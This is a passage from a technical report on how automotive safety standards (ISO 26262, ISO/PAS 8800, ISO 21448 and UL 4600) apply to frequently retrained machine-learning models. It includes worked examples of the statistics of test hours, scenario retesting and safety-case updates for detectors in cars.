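t is the total service time of all units, T is the average time between incidents that the maker must demonstrate, C is the confidence level and f is the number of incidents so far. An incident is an event, caused by the component and observable by the maker, that could have led to a breach of a safety goal. χ² is a value from standard tables of the chi-squared distribution. With no incidents, the formula reduces to the zero-failure formula. The required confidence is only 70%, so the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 3.

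Level D permits one incident per billion hours, which means a requirement of 1.2 billion hours without an incident. Schlummer worked from the 2010 draft of the standard, but Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* finds the same formula and confidence level in the 2018 edition. The last two columns below use Schlummer's figure of 400 driving hours per car per year.

| Level | Permitted incidents per hour | Hours without an incident | Cars needed if the version stays for a year | Cars needed if it stays for four weeks |
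|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 12 million | 30,000 | 390,000 |
| B and C | 1 in 100 million | 120 million | 300,000 | 3.9 million |
| D | 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 3 million | 39 million |

A single incident roughly doubles the required hours, since the multiplier rises from 1.2 to 2.4. The standard also has an interim limit, three times looser, for a component with no incidents so far, which would cut the level D requirement to about 400 million hours. Schlummer notes that the standard does not include a reason for the factor of three.

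A large manufacturer can reach these totals with a part that stays the same, such as a brake controller in a popular car. Reaching them with a retrained model is much harder. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 robotaxis, even driving day and night, would collect 2.7 million hours in four weeks, less than a quarter of the requirement for level A. A fleet of 20,000 would pass 13 million hours and meet that requirement, but the model would still fail because each unit must also have been under observation for at least a year, regardless of fleet size.

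The maker could try to carry the hours over from the previous version. Schlummer explains that a change counts as harmless only if the maker shows that it definitely has no effect on safety. This includes changes to configuration or calibration data if they affect behaviour in a way that could breach a safety goal, so a maker can hardly exempt new weights by calling them data. Retraining can turn many old successes into failures, so few makers could show that it has no effect on safety. Morikawa and Matsubara read the condition still more strictly and require the same binary file on the same chip. A neighbouring component can also lose its credit after retraining, because updates to parts that interact with it need analysis too.

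Other industries have similar rules. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a railway standard that recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for its two highest levels, with detailed records of even minor changes. This is far fewer hours than for cars but twice the minimum period, so a frequently retrained system would not qualify there either.

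The strict conditions are reasonable because service hours are weak evidence about software. Analog Devices points out that software failures depend more on inputs than on elapsed time, that drivers often don't report minor glitches, and that a thousand units running for a thousand hours may not equal one unit running for a million. A full year of service at least covers every season, including the low winter sun that a fleet driven only in June would not encounter.

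### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a 172-page supplement for AI in vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" as well as by ordinary errors and hardware faults. An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate answer from a model, whether or not anything is broken. The document extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models and focuses mostly on machine learning. ISO 26262 still applies to faults in the hardware and conventional code that run the model.

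The safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the requirements the vehicle's designers place on the AI system. Engineers refine these into requirements they can test on a model. They then choose a model type and architecture, prepare the data, train the model, and test it alone and in the vehicle. Whenever testing or use reveals a weakness, they return to an earlier step.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives data its own lifecycle, from collection through checking to maintenance. The manufacturer must look for gaps in the data that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and must be able to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement. Salay and colleagues wanted rules for training data because the data replaces a specification, and these requirements partly provide them. One annex shows how to adapt the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning, and another covers how to identify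 software units within neural networks.

The maker collects its evidence in an assurance argument, which works like a safety case for the AI system. The argument breaks the main claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A draft ISO issued in August 2024 includes periodic re-evaluation of this argument after the car is on the road. The chapter on re-evaluation covers, in order, collecting field data, judging the risk, choosing countermeasures, retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. This makes retraining a planned stage of the product's life, but the order of the steps implies that every retrained model needs new validation and approval before it returns to the cars.

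### A stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through the lifecycle for a camera-based model that finds road signs for a self-driving car. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this and the car's braking distance, they derive three requirements. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the model must detect it in the right place in 95% of video frames. When there is no sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames. The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

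Hawkins then turns these into mean average precision, a single score that engineers can use in training. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The model must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

The data requirements concern relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The car will drive in Britain, but the roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, so staff remove signs that Britain does not use. They merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and reduce the surplus of speed-limit signs. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so they add synthetic examples. Completeness requires samples of every feasible combination of conditions. Hawkins's list allows up to 1,728 combinations, and with 43 types of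 sign that makes about 74,000 cases, which is more than the number of images. Even for a simple detector, synthetic images have to supply many of the missing cases, and someone has to show that they resemble real ones.

To save time, training starts from the weights of a network that an autonomous truck used earlier, but the truck's test results do not count towards the new detector's approval. The engineers train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team prepare the final test images, including difficult combinations such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model stays above 0.90 until the simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

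This chain helps the maker see what to repeat after retraining. The three vehicle-level requirements stay the same as long as the car and its roads do. The maker has to redo the checks on new images, the choice of model, the final tests, and the parts of the argument that depend on them. Much of that can run automatically, so a release every few weeks is conceivable.

The figures also allow regressions. A retrained model could miss more signs but raise fewer false alarms and still score 0.90. Hawkins does require a justification that the combined score satisfies all three original requirements, and a careful maker would test each requirement separately for every release. But a model could meet even the 95% rule by detecting 19 signs in every frame and always missing the twentieth. Repeated use also makes the final test set less reliable, because engineers who reject candidates on the same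 images month after month gradually select models that suit those images.

### A faster kind of document

PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses when an industry needs guidance urgently. The experts must agree on it and the committee must approve it, but it skips the later votes among all national members that a full standard must pass. After three years the committee reviews it and can extend it once for another three. It must then become a different type of document or lapse. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore due for review by December 2027 and can last as a PAS until December 2030 at most.

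ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, only 14 months after publication. The committee had planned to split it into two further specifications but abandoned them, dropping *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in March. On 7 October it registered two full standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, including the safety lifecycle. Later parts can then cover particular methods, such as machine learning, and new ones as they appear.

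This division could help the standard keep up, because the committee could replace a part on one kind of model without reopening the general requirements. But the initial work would be slow. A default three-year project would finish in October 2029, and the existing specification would need its extension to last until then. Two supporting DIN projects began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Both will produce technical reports, which give information but set no requirements.

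### Missing targets for models

In the stop-sign example, the 95% and 0.90 figures come from the engineers' own analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 requires "sufficient" measures and a justification for them, but does not say how accurate a model at level B or level D must be. Two makers with the same hazard could choose different thresholds and both follow the document. An assessor can criticise their reasoning, but the document gives no figure to compare their thresholds with.

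One argument for leaving the numbers out is that the right error rate per frame depends on how many frames the car gets, what other sensors it has and whether a monitor can catch the mistake. A single figure for all detectors at level D would be too strict for some cars and too lax for others, and one that suited today's models might soon be outdated. A target for the whole vehicle avoids much of this difficulty because the maker can decide how the parts should meet it.

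A new ISO project under joint Chinese and American leadership follows this approach. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, announced it on 8 September. According to the report, existing international standards for AI in cars contain only general principles and lack detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the project aimed to turn those principles into measurable indicators. He cited a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems and driving situations. The project will also cover risks from developing a model further, which would include retraining.

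Li's figure is a thousand times looser than the incident limit for level A in the proven-in-use table. The two are comparable only if "incident" means the same thing in both, and the announcement does not define the term. Li's limit could be fairly strict if incidents include every unnecessary hard stop, but it would be very weak if they include only serious crashes.

A limit of this size is practical to retest when a product changes often. Showing at 95% confidence that a new version meets the limit takes about 30,000 hours without an incident, which a fleet of 4,000 cars can drive in under eight hours. If ten subsystems shared the limit equally, each would need 300,000 hours, or about three days of continuous driving by the same fleet. A maker could repeat such a test for every four-weekly release, which is impossible with the 1.2 billion hours needed for level D.

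## ISO 21448 (SOTIF): hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with faults and assumes that the specified function is safe, so it offers little help when a pedestrian detector works as built but misses somebody in a dark coat. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They point out that without a requirement to slow down for potholes, an analysis under ISO 26262 never considers them. Even a clear requirement can be impossible to meet every time. No current system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, so a process that requires engineers to resolve every error they find never ends.

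ISO 21448 fills this gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is badly specified or not capable enough. ISO issued it in January 2019 as a publicly available specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports from the specification's text that it covered driver assistance up to Level 2, where the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching, and was probably insufficient for higher levels. The full standard of June 2022 covers every level of automation and adds a chapter on the period after release, according to its foreword (ISO, 2022).

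ISO is revising the standard. DIN dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025, and ISO's project record for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that work on a draft second edition began on 3 July 2026. On ISO's default three-year schedule, the new edition would appear in late 2028.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. The specification may omit something, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology may be inadequate, such as a sensor with too short a range. The weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only when a specific condition in a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car,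 and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. Foreseeable misuse can also be a trigger, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway function in town.

Trained models have weaknesses of both kinds. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) mentions unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent reactions to similar inputs. Inconsistency makes triggering conditions hard to list, because the difference between a detected pedestrian and a missed one may be too slight for an engineer to describe.

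### Four areas of scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers change the function to handle known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones so they can address those too. Some risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to show that it is low enough. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A single scenario, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, may carry more risk than a thousand very rare ones.

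Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car as well as the road. Fog belongs in area 2 if the car's detector fails in fog, and in area 1 if it still works. The classification therefore applies to one version of a system, and a scenario's area can change when the system is updated.

### The loop

Engineers first describe the function and look for hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason. They drop any behaviour that harms nobody or whose result people on the road can generally control. For the rest, they set a limit for acceptable risk and look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to the behaviour.

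If the risk looks too high, they modify the function and begin again. They can improve a sensor, restrict where the function works, hand control back to the driver or make misuse harder. Werling and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, in which something enters the car's lane from slow traffic alongside. Their simulation predicted about 1.1 injuries of the more serious grades per million hours, roughly ten times the budget for the whole system. Lowering the top speed would have made the function unavailable too often, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane.

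Once the design looks acceptable, the maker tests the known scenarios, first on sensing, planning, and the brakes and steering separately, then on the whole vehicle. The maker searches for unknown scenarios through long drives and through simulations that vary speeds, positions and weather. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags any in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit. A flagged scenario is now known, so it moves from area 3 to area 2, and the maker can rerun it on every later version.

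Reviewers then judge the remaining risk and recommend for or against release. Before release, the maker must set up a process for monitoring the cars in use.

### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is reasonable. A validation target is the test result that would show, with enough confidence, that the car meets the criterion. The standard gives a worked example of an emergency brake that stops the car for no reason, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation. Needless stops must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

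Suppose that drivers in one country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 120,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 5 million kilometres. With a safety factor of two, the limit A becomes one needless stop per 10 million kilometres. The required distance τ follows from the zero-failure formula:

τ = −ln(α) / A

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. If α is 5%, τ is about 30 million kilometres without a needless stop. A hundred test cars driving 500 km a day would need 600 days to cover that distance. If one car brakes needlessly on day 599, the system fails the test. The maker cannot simply extend the test, because repeated extensions would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

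This is stricter than necessary, since most needless stops cause no collision. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, only one stop in 50 ends in a crash. The limit then rises to one stop per 200,000 km, and the test shrinks to 600,000 km, or 12 days. A maker could repeat that for every release. But the saving depends on the two percentages, and Betschinske and colleagues note that such probabilities can depend on the system itself. If a retrained model made most of its needless stops in dense traffic, another car would be close behind in more than 20% of cases.

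Frequent retesting is easiest when a driver can step in. Werling and colleagues suggest one failure per 1,000 hours as a possible limit for a lane-keeping aid that cannot steer sharply. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred cars could drive in 30 hours. Without an attentive driver, the limit has to be far stricter. In that case, the standard suggests dividing the vehicle's risk limit into targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find its guidance on how to do this vague. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road tests and found that none could fully replace them.

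### A retrained pedestrian detector in the loop

Suppose the maker of an emergency brake retrains its pedestrian detector on extra night-time images and changes nothing else. The hazards, the acceptable risk and the list of known scenarios stay the same, but the maker no longer knows how the detector behaves in those scenarios.

| Scenario | Area before | Check on the new version | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|
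| Stopping on ice after an artificial detection signal | 1 | Old result still applies | 1 |
| Adult crossing on a dry day | 1 | Rerun, detected | 1 |
| Adult in a dark coat at night | 2 | Rerun, detected | 1 |
| Adult in low winter sun | 1 | Rerun, missed | 2 |
| Person carrying a large mirror, never tested | 4 | None, would be missed | 3 |

The test on ice stays valid because it does not involve the detector. Tests of the planning software carry over only if the detector's errors keep the same pattern. A planner that tolerates occasional errors of half a metre may perform poorly when detections flicker on and off. Every scenario that depends on recognising a pedestrian needs to be rerun, and a cautious maker would treat each one as hazardous until then.

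Low winter sun moves back into area 2 because retraining can alter any of the weights, including those that had handled glare. Rerunning the scenario catalogue finds this ordinary regression. The failure involving the person with the mirror is harder to detect. The old version would have coped, but nobody knew that, so there is no recorded success to compare with the new failure. Even a rerun of the whole catalogue would miss the change, so the maker has to search for unknown scenarios again.

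An average score could hide the detector's failures in low sun. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, proposes a separate target for each triggering condition. The manufacturer supplies the frequency of each condition and the detector's share of the permitted risk. If the data cannot show that the detector meets its target in a condition, engineers record more independent examples of that condition or ask for a larger share of the risk.

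Some statistical evidence remains valid after retraining. In the standard, the rate of missed objects is how often an object appears multiplied by the probability that the system misses it. Retraining the detector hardly changes the number of pedestrians on the road, so the maker mainly needs to remeasure the probability of a miss. It can do this by running the new model on old recordings, provided it can show that they still represent how the car is used.

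Other sensors can also reduce the risk when a retrained model misses more pedestrians. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. The predicted chance that the car fails to brake is 1.1 in 100,000. If the sensor with no misses is the camera, and its retrained model misses four, the same formula gives 3.1 in 100,000. The maker has to repeat 1,000 encounters for one sensor instead of about 100,000 for the whole car. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and heavy rain could blind two of them at once.

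### What field monitoring can catch

The chapter on operation requires the maker to keep checking the risk estimate after release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the maker may have to reopen the estimate after discovering a new hazard or triggering condition, or when traffic rules or the environment change. On-board recorders can capture emergency reactions, unexpected driver takeovers and safe stops the car made on its own. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every such stop across the fleet. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the company switches the function off there.

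ISO 21448 covers monitoring after release, which makes it better suited to changing products than a standard that applies only until approval. Switching off an unsafe function can protect people within hours, while engineers prepare a new model. But monitoring depends on the car or its driver detecting that something went wrong. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car may record nothing.

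Monitoring also begins after the public has received the new version, so the safety of each release still depends on the earlier steps. The standard's wording fits retraining awkwardly because it defines a functional modification as a change to the functional specification, and retraining on new data usually doesn't change that specification. However, its list of remedies includes modifying the system, which would cover new weights. A maker should therefore send a retrained model back through the loop, but must use an impact analysis to decide how much of the loop to repeat.

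### Research on continuous monitoring

That analysis is slow in practice. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight automotive practitioners and studied standards and literature. They identified nine challenges, from impact analysis to keeping the safety argument up to date. A hazard analysis takes weeks to months, and even a slight change to the speed range can mean revising it. Companies therefore tend to save up changes and analyse them together, which delays both the improvements and the field data the engineers need. The sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own industrial contacts, but the delay is a serious obstacle to releases every four weeks. Retraining that leaves the function and its conditions of use unchanged may avoid a new hazard analysis, but it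 still requires new tests.

Researchers have proposed several ways to speed this up. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) outlines a pipeline that automates safety assessment alongside software delivery, but leaves automatic impact analysis after release to future work. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) ties field data to the safety argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Breaching a threshold prompts engineers to update the argument before the risk becomes unreasonable. Edward Schwalb's framework, summarised in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023), uses Bayesian probabilities to tighten the estimate of remaining risk step by step and to tell improvements from regressions.

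A newer ISO document, ISO/TS 5083 of 2025, already treats monitoring and field updates as stages in the life of an automated vehicle, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). There is still little evidence from real fleets that these methods detect a bad update early enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of them at Mercedes-Benz, want to use customers' cars to learn how often each scenario occurs, but they had not yet decided how to represent the way a scenario's features vary together.

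### Counting the unknown

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how large the set of hazardous scenarios is, or how completely a collection of tests covers the real world. The paper reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements.

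*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the problem that finding more scenarios may not help much if hazards are numerous and individually rare. Suppose 10,000 different conditions each cause a detector to fail once per billion kilometres. Together they cause one failure per 100,000 kilometres. After 10 million kilometres, the maker has encountered about 100 of these conditions, and fixing them all reduces the failure rate by only 1%.

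The standard's best answer to the objection is statistical evidence that the car rarely encounters any of the unknown conditions, so the maker does not need to count them. A long enough failure-free drive on representative roads puts an upper limit on their combined rate. This requires a great deal of driving but largely answers the objection for a fixed design. If the model is retrained, only part of the result may still apply to it.

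## UL 4600: a safety case that must be kept up to date

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the maker to write a safety case and keep revising it throughout the product's life. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Like the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, it divides a broad claim, such as that a driverless car is safe enough for the roads of one city, into narrower claims that a test, an analysis or a record can support. A maker that retrains its pedestrian detector needs to know which of these claims depended on the old version of the detector.

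### Topics instead of methods

The idea for the standard came from an industry event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers had not agreed on which sensors a driverless car needs or how to test one, so a standard that prescribed either would have excluded some designs and soon become outdated. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the technical work, said the aim was to standardise the safety case instead of the product. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit body separate from the testing company UL, published the first edition on 1 April 2020.

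Most of UL 4600's 281 pages list things developers might overlook, from lightning striking a moving car to pieces of black tyre tread lying on a newly paved black road. Each clause states a requirement, and "prompt elements" below it give more specific points for the safety case to address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Developers may leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle, but they cannot treat the lists as complete. The scope text of the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

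The topics a safety standard lists go out of date more slowly than the methods it prescribes. Some of the software methods in ISO 26262 make sense only for hand-written code, whereas a prompt about missed objects applies to a detector of any architecture. But UL 4600 does not replace the ISO standards. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella and expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or a military equivalent underneath it.

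### The clauses that deal with change

Chapter 8 contains the rules on machine learning, sensing and perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* found that the draft put to the vote required a maker claiming acceptable perception to give at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The standard's scope also includes the effects of incomplete or biased data, such as training data and field reports, according to the text reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. A maker that retrains on thousands of new night-time images therefore has to consider what those images leave out.

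Clause 14.6.2 requires the maker to reduce the risks that software updates bring. The impact analysis for an update must also consider whether the safety measurements need updating. A note in chapter 9 requires the maker to link each measurement to the version it came from. Without that link, a year of good results from the old version could be mistaken for evidence about the new one.

Chapter 16 requires makers to collect measurements from the field that contradict the safety case and use them to improve the product. A prompt in the chapter on risk also highly recommends comparing early warning signs with the harm that later occurs, so that engineers can correct signs that predict it poorly.

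According to Koopman's answers, experts within the development team judge the safety case's technical substance, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. This audit is fairly easy to repeat after retraining, but it relies on the developers having judged the evidence well.

### Safety performance indicators

The measurements in chapter 16 are safety performance indicators (SPIs). The 2020 text described them only as performance metrics related to safety, and people began applying the term to almost any metric. Koopman and Kane (2021) therefore proposed a stricter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. Under their definition, an SPI must have a measured value, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that the comparison supports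 or contradicts. How smoothly a car corners may matter to passengers, but it is not an SPI if no safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not an SPI either until somebody works out what rate is tolerable given the car's other sensors.

Lagging SPIs, such as the number of collisions, measure harm that has already happened. Leading SPIs include pedestrians missed by one sensor and unexpected emergency stops. UL 4600 does not allow a maker to rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators are essential for a frequently retrained model, because a version may be replaced before it has driven far enough for a rise in serious crashes to be detectable.

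One bad event does not always breach an SPI. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, and the maker needs the whole fleet's record to tell whether incidents are too frequent. When a breach does occur, Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find the cause and then choose a response in proportion to the risk, such as lowering the speed, keeping the cars off certain roads or taking the fleet off the road. The maker may also have to change the training data or the safety case. A larger fleet leaves less time to respond, because more cars encounter the same weakness every day.

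### A safety case for automatic braking

Suppose a driverless car has to brake for a stationary car ahead on dry city streets, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h. Most of the numbers below come from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which tested a laser-based detector on recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany. The research group includes two of the researchers who reviewed ISO 26262.

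The detector processes ten frames a second, and a comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames. A tracker keeps track of the stationary car when the detector occasionally misses it, and loses the car only after nine missed frames in a row. Physics and simulation showed that five further missed frames could interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash, so an approach with fewer than 14 missed frames is safe.

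| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The brakes can slow the car by 2.86 metres per second every second | Track tests |
| 2. The car stops in time if the detector misses fewer than 14 frames | Physics and simulation |
| 3. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of approaches | Share of such scenes in the recordings |
| 4. The detector misses 14 or more frames in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches | Detector tests on 1,546 frames, combined with claim 3 |

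The fourth claim takes some arithmetic. If the detector misses a share m of N test frames, the true rate could be somewhat higher by chance, so Salay and colleagues use a cautious estimate p:

p = m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

The detector missed 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. This makes p 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11.0% for crowded ones, where the small sample leaves more room for error. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is

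P = Σ C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. P is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the total is 1 in 10,000, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the crowded scenes.

An SPI for the fourth claim could be the share of approaches in which the detector misses the stationary car in 14 or more frames, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Once the car has stopped, software can count the misses in the recording. At the threshold, a hundred cars that each make 200 approaches a day would produce about two such events daily. The SPI is a leading indicator because 14 scattered misses rarely cause a crash.

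The figures are far too weak for a real product. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, count every approach with 14 misses as a crash, so the limit allows a crash every 5,000 km. A real safety case would also need claims about needless braking, other road users and bad weather.

### Retraining the detector

Now suppose the maker retrains the detector and runs it on the same 1,546 frames. The results for the new version are invented.

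| | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ordinary scenes | 77 of 1,479 | 60 of 1,479 |
| Misses in crowded scenes | 3 of 67 | 6 of 67 |
| All misses | 80 | 66 |
| Approaches with 14 or more misses | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 220 |

The new detector misses fewer frames overall, but the fourth claim no longer holds. Three extra misses in crowded scenes raise the cautious estimate of the miss rate there from 11% to 18%, and the chance of 14 misses in one approach rises much faster than the miss rate.

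The maker may not need to retrain again. If it tested the new detector on 6,700 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the estimate would fall to just under 10%, and the limit for all approaches would be about 1 in 30,000. The fourth claim would then hold comfortably.

Most of the evidence for the other claims still applies. The brakes are the same, and so is the share of crowded scenes, unless the car chooses its routes to suit the detector's weaknesses. The second claim stands if the new detector still processes ten frames a second and the tracker still tolerates nine misses in a row. The assessor would need to see the impact analysis, the new test results for each kind of scene and a short check of those two conditions, but not the brake tests. The SPI's threshold stays the same, but its count restarts at zero for the new version.

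### Two ways to limit the work

Salay and colleagues designed their argument for this situation. Its structure depends on what the detector has to do, not on how a particular detector does it. Retraining directly affects only the numerical limits on missed frames, and software can automatically recalculate the limits higher in the argument. The same test frames can be reused, though they gradually become less reliable with repeated use.

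The method's main weakness is that it assumes misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, since a detector that misses an odd-looking trailer in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The calculation could then greatly understate the risk. They also worked through only one hazard, so it is unknown how much effort the method would save on a whole car.

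Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, find the affected evidence differently. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case treats false detections as harmless because whatever is following the vehicle keeps a long enough braking distance. The researchers turn this assumption into a logical formula and tag it with terms such as "braking distance" and "false positive". If the factory introduces faster vehicles, an engineer searches for "braking distance", finds the formula and checks whether it still holds.

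If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer only needs to update the stored values. If some of it is no longer valid, the team may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. A change in what the model does, such as labelling every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects, can require people to rebuild the argument.

Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but reported no measurements of the time it saves or the effects it misses. A search finds only connections that someone has tagged. In the braking example, a search for "detection" would find the fourth claim, but it would find the second only if an engineer had noted that the tracker depends on the detector. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests anyway, in case the argument has gaps.

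The two methods work well together because one finds the affected claims and the other recalculates them. Neither replaces the tests. The calculation can also use measurements from vehicles in use, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

### Three editions in three years

The second edition of UL 4600 appeared on 15 March 2022 and the third a year later. ISO, by contrast, took seven years to publish the second edition of ISO 26262 and will need about nine more for the third. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists changes to the rules on safety cases, sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third edition added examples for driverless trucks, according to the organization's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

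Koopman attributes this pace to "continuous maintenance", which lets the publisher revise the standard when needed instead of waiting for a minimum period such as five years. Voting is also simpler than for a full ISO standard, which has to pass votes among national bodies. A single panel of 31 experts approved the first edition, and UL Standards & Engagement says there are now nearly 40 voting members. Work on trucks moved faster once the organisers dropped plans for a separate standard and merged the two panels.

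Frequent revisions may force developers to rework their safety cases repeatedly. Koopman says the panel therefore considers compatibility with earlier editions, and developers may claim conformance to an older edition for a reasonable transition period.

In 2020 the publisher expected an update about once a year, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed the 2023 edition as the most recent. That gap of more than three years is longer than ISO's default period for a whole project. A list of topics may need fewer changes as it matures. Continuous maintenance also makes quick revision possible, but somebody still has to propose the changes and get them through a vote.

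### Who follows it

Conformance is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. UL Standards & Engagement accepts that companies may use UL 4600 as guidance, and notes that Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to it in their published accounts of their safety cases. Gatik, which runs delivery trucks for retailers, calls the standard the foundation of its safety case framework. Such references show only that a company has drawn on the standard, not that it conforms to all of it.

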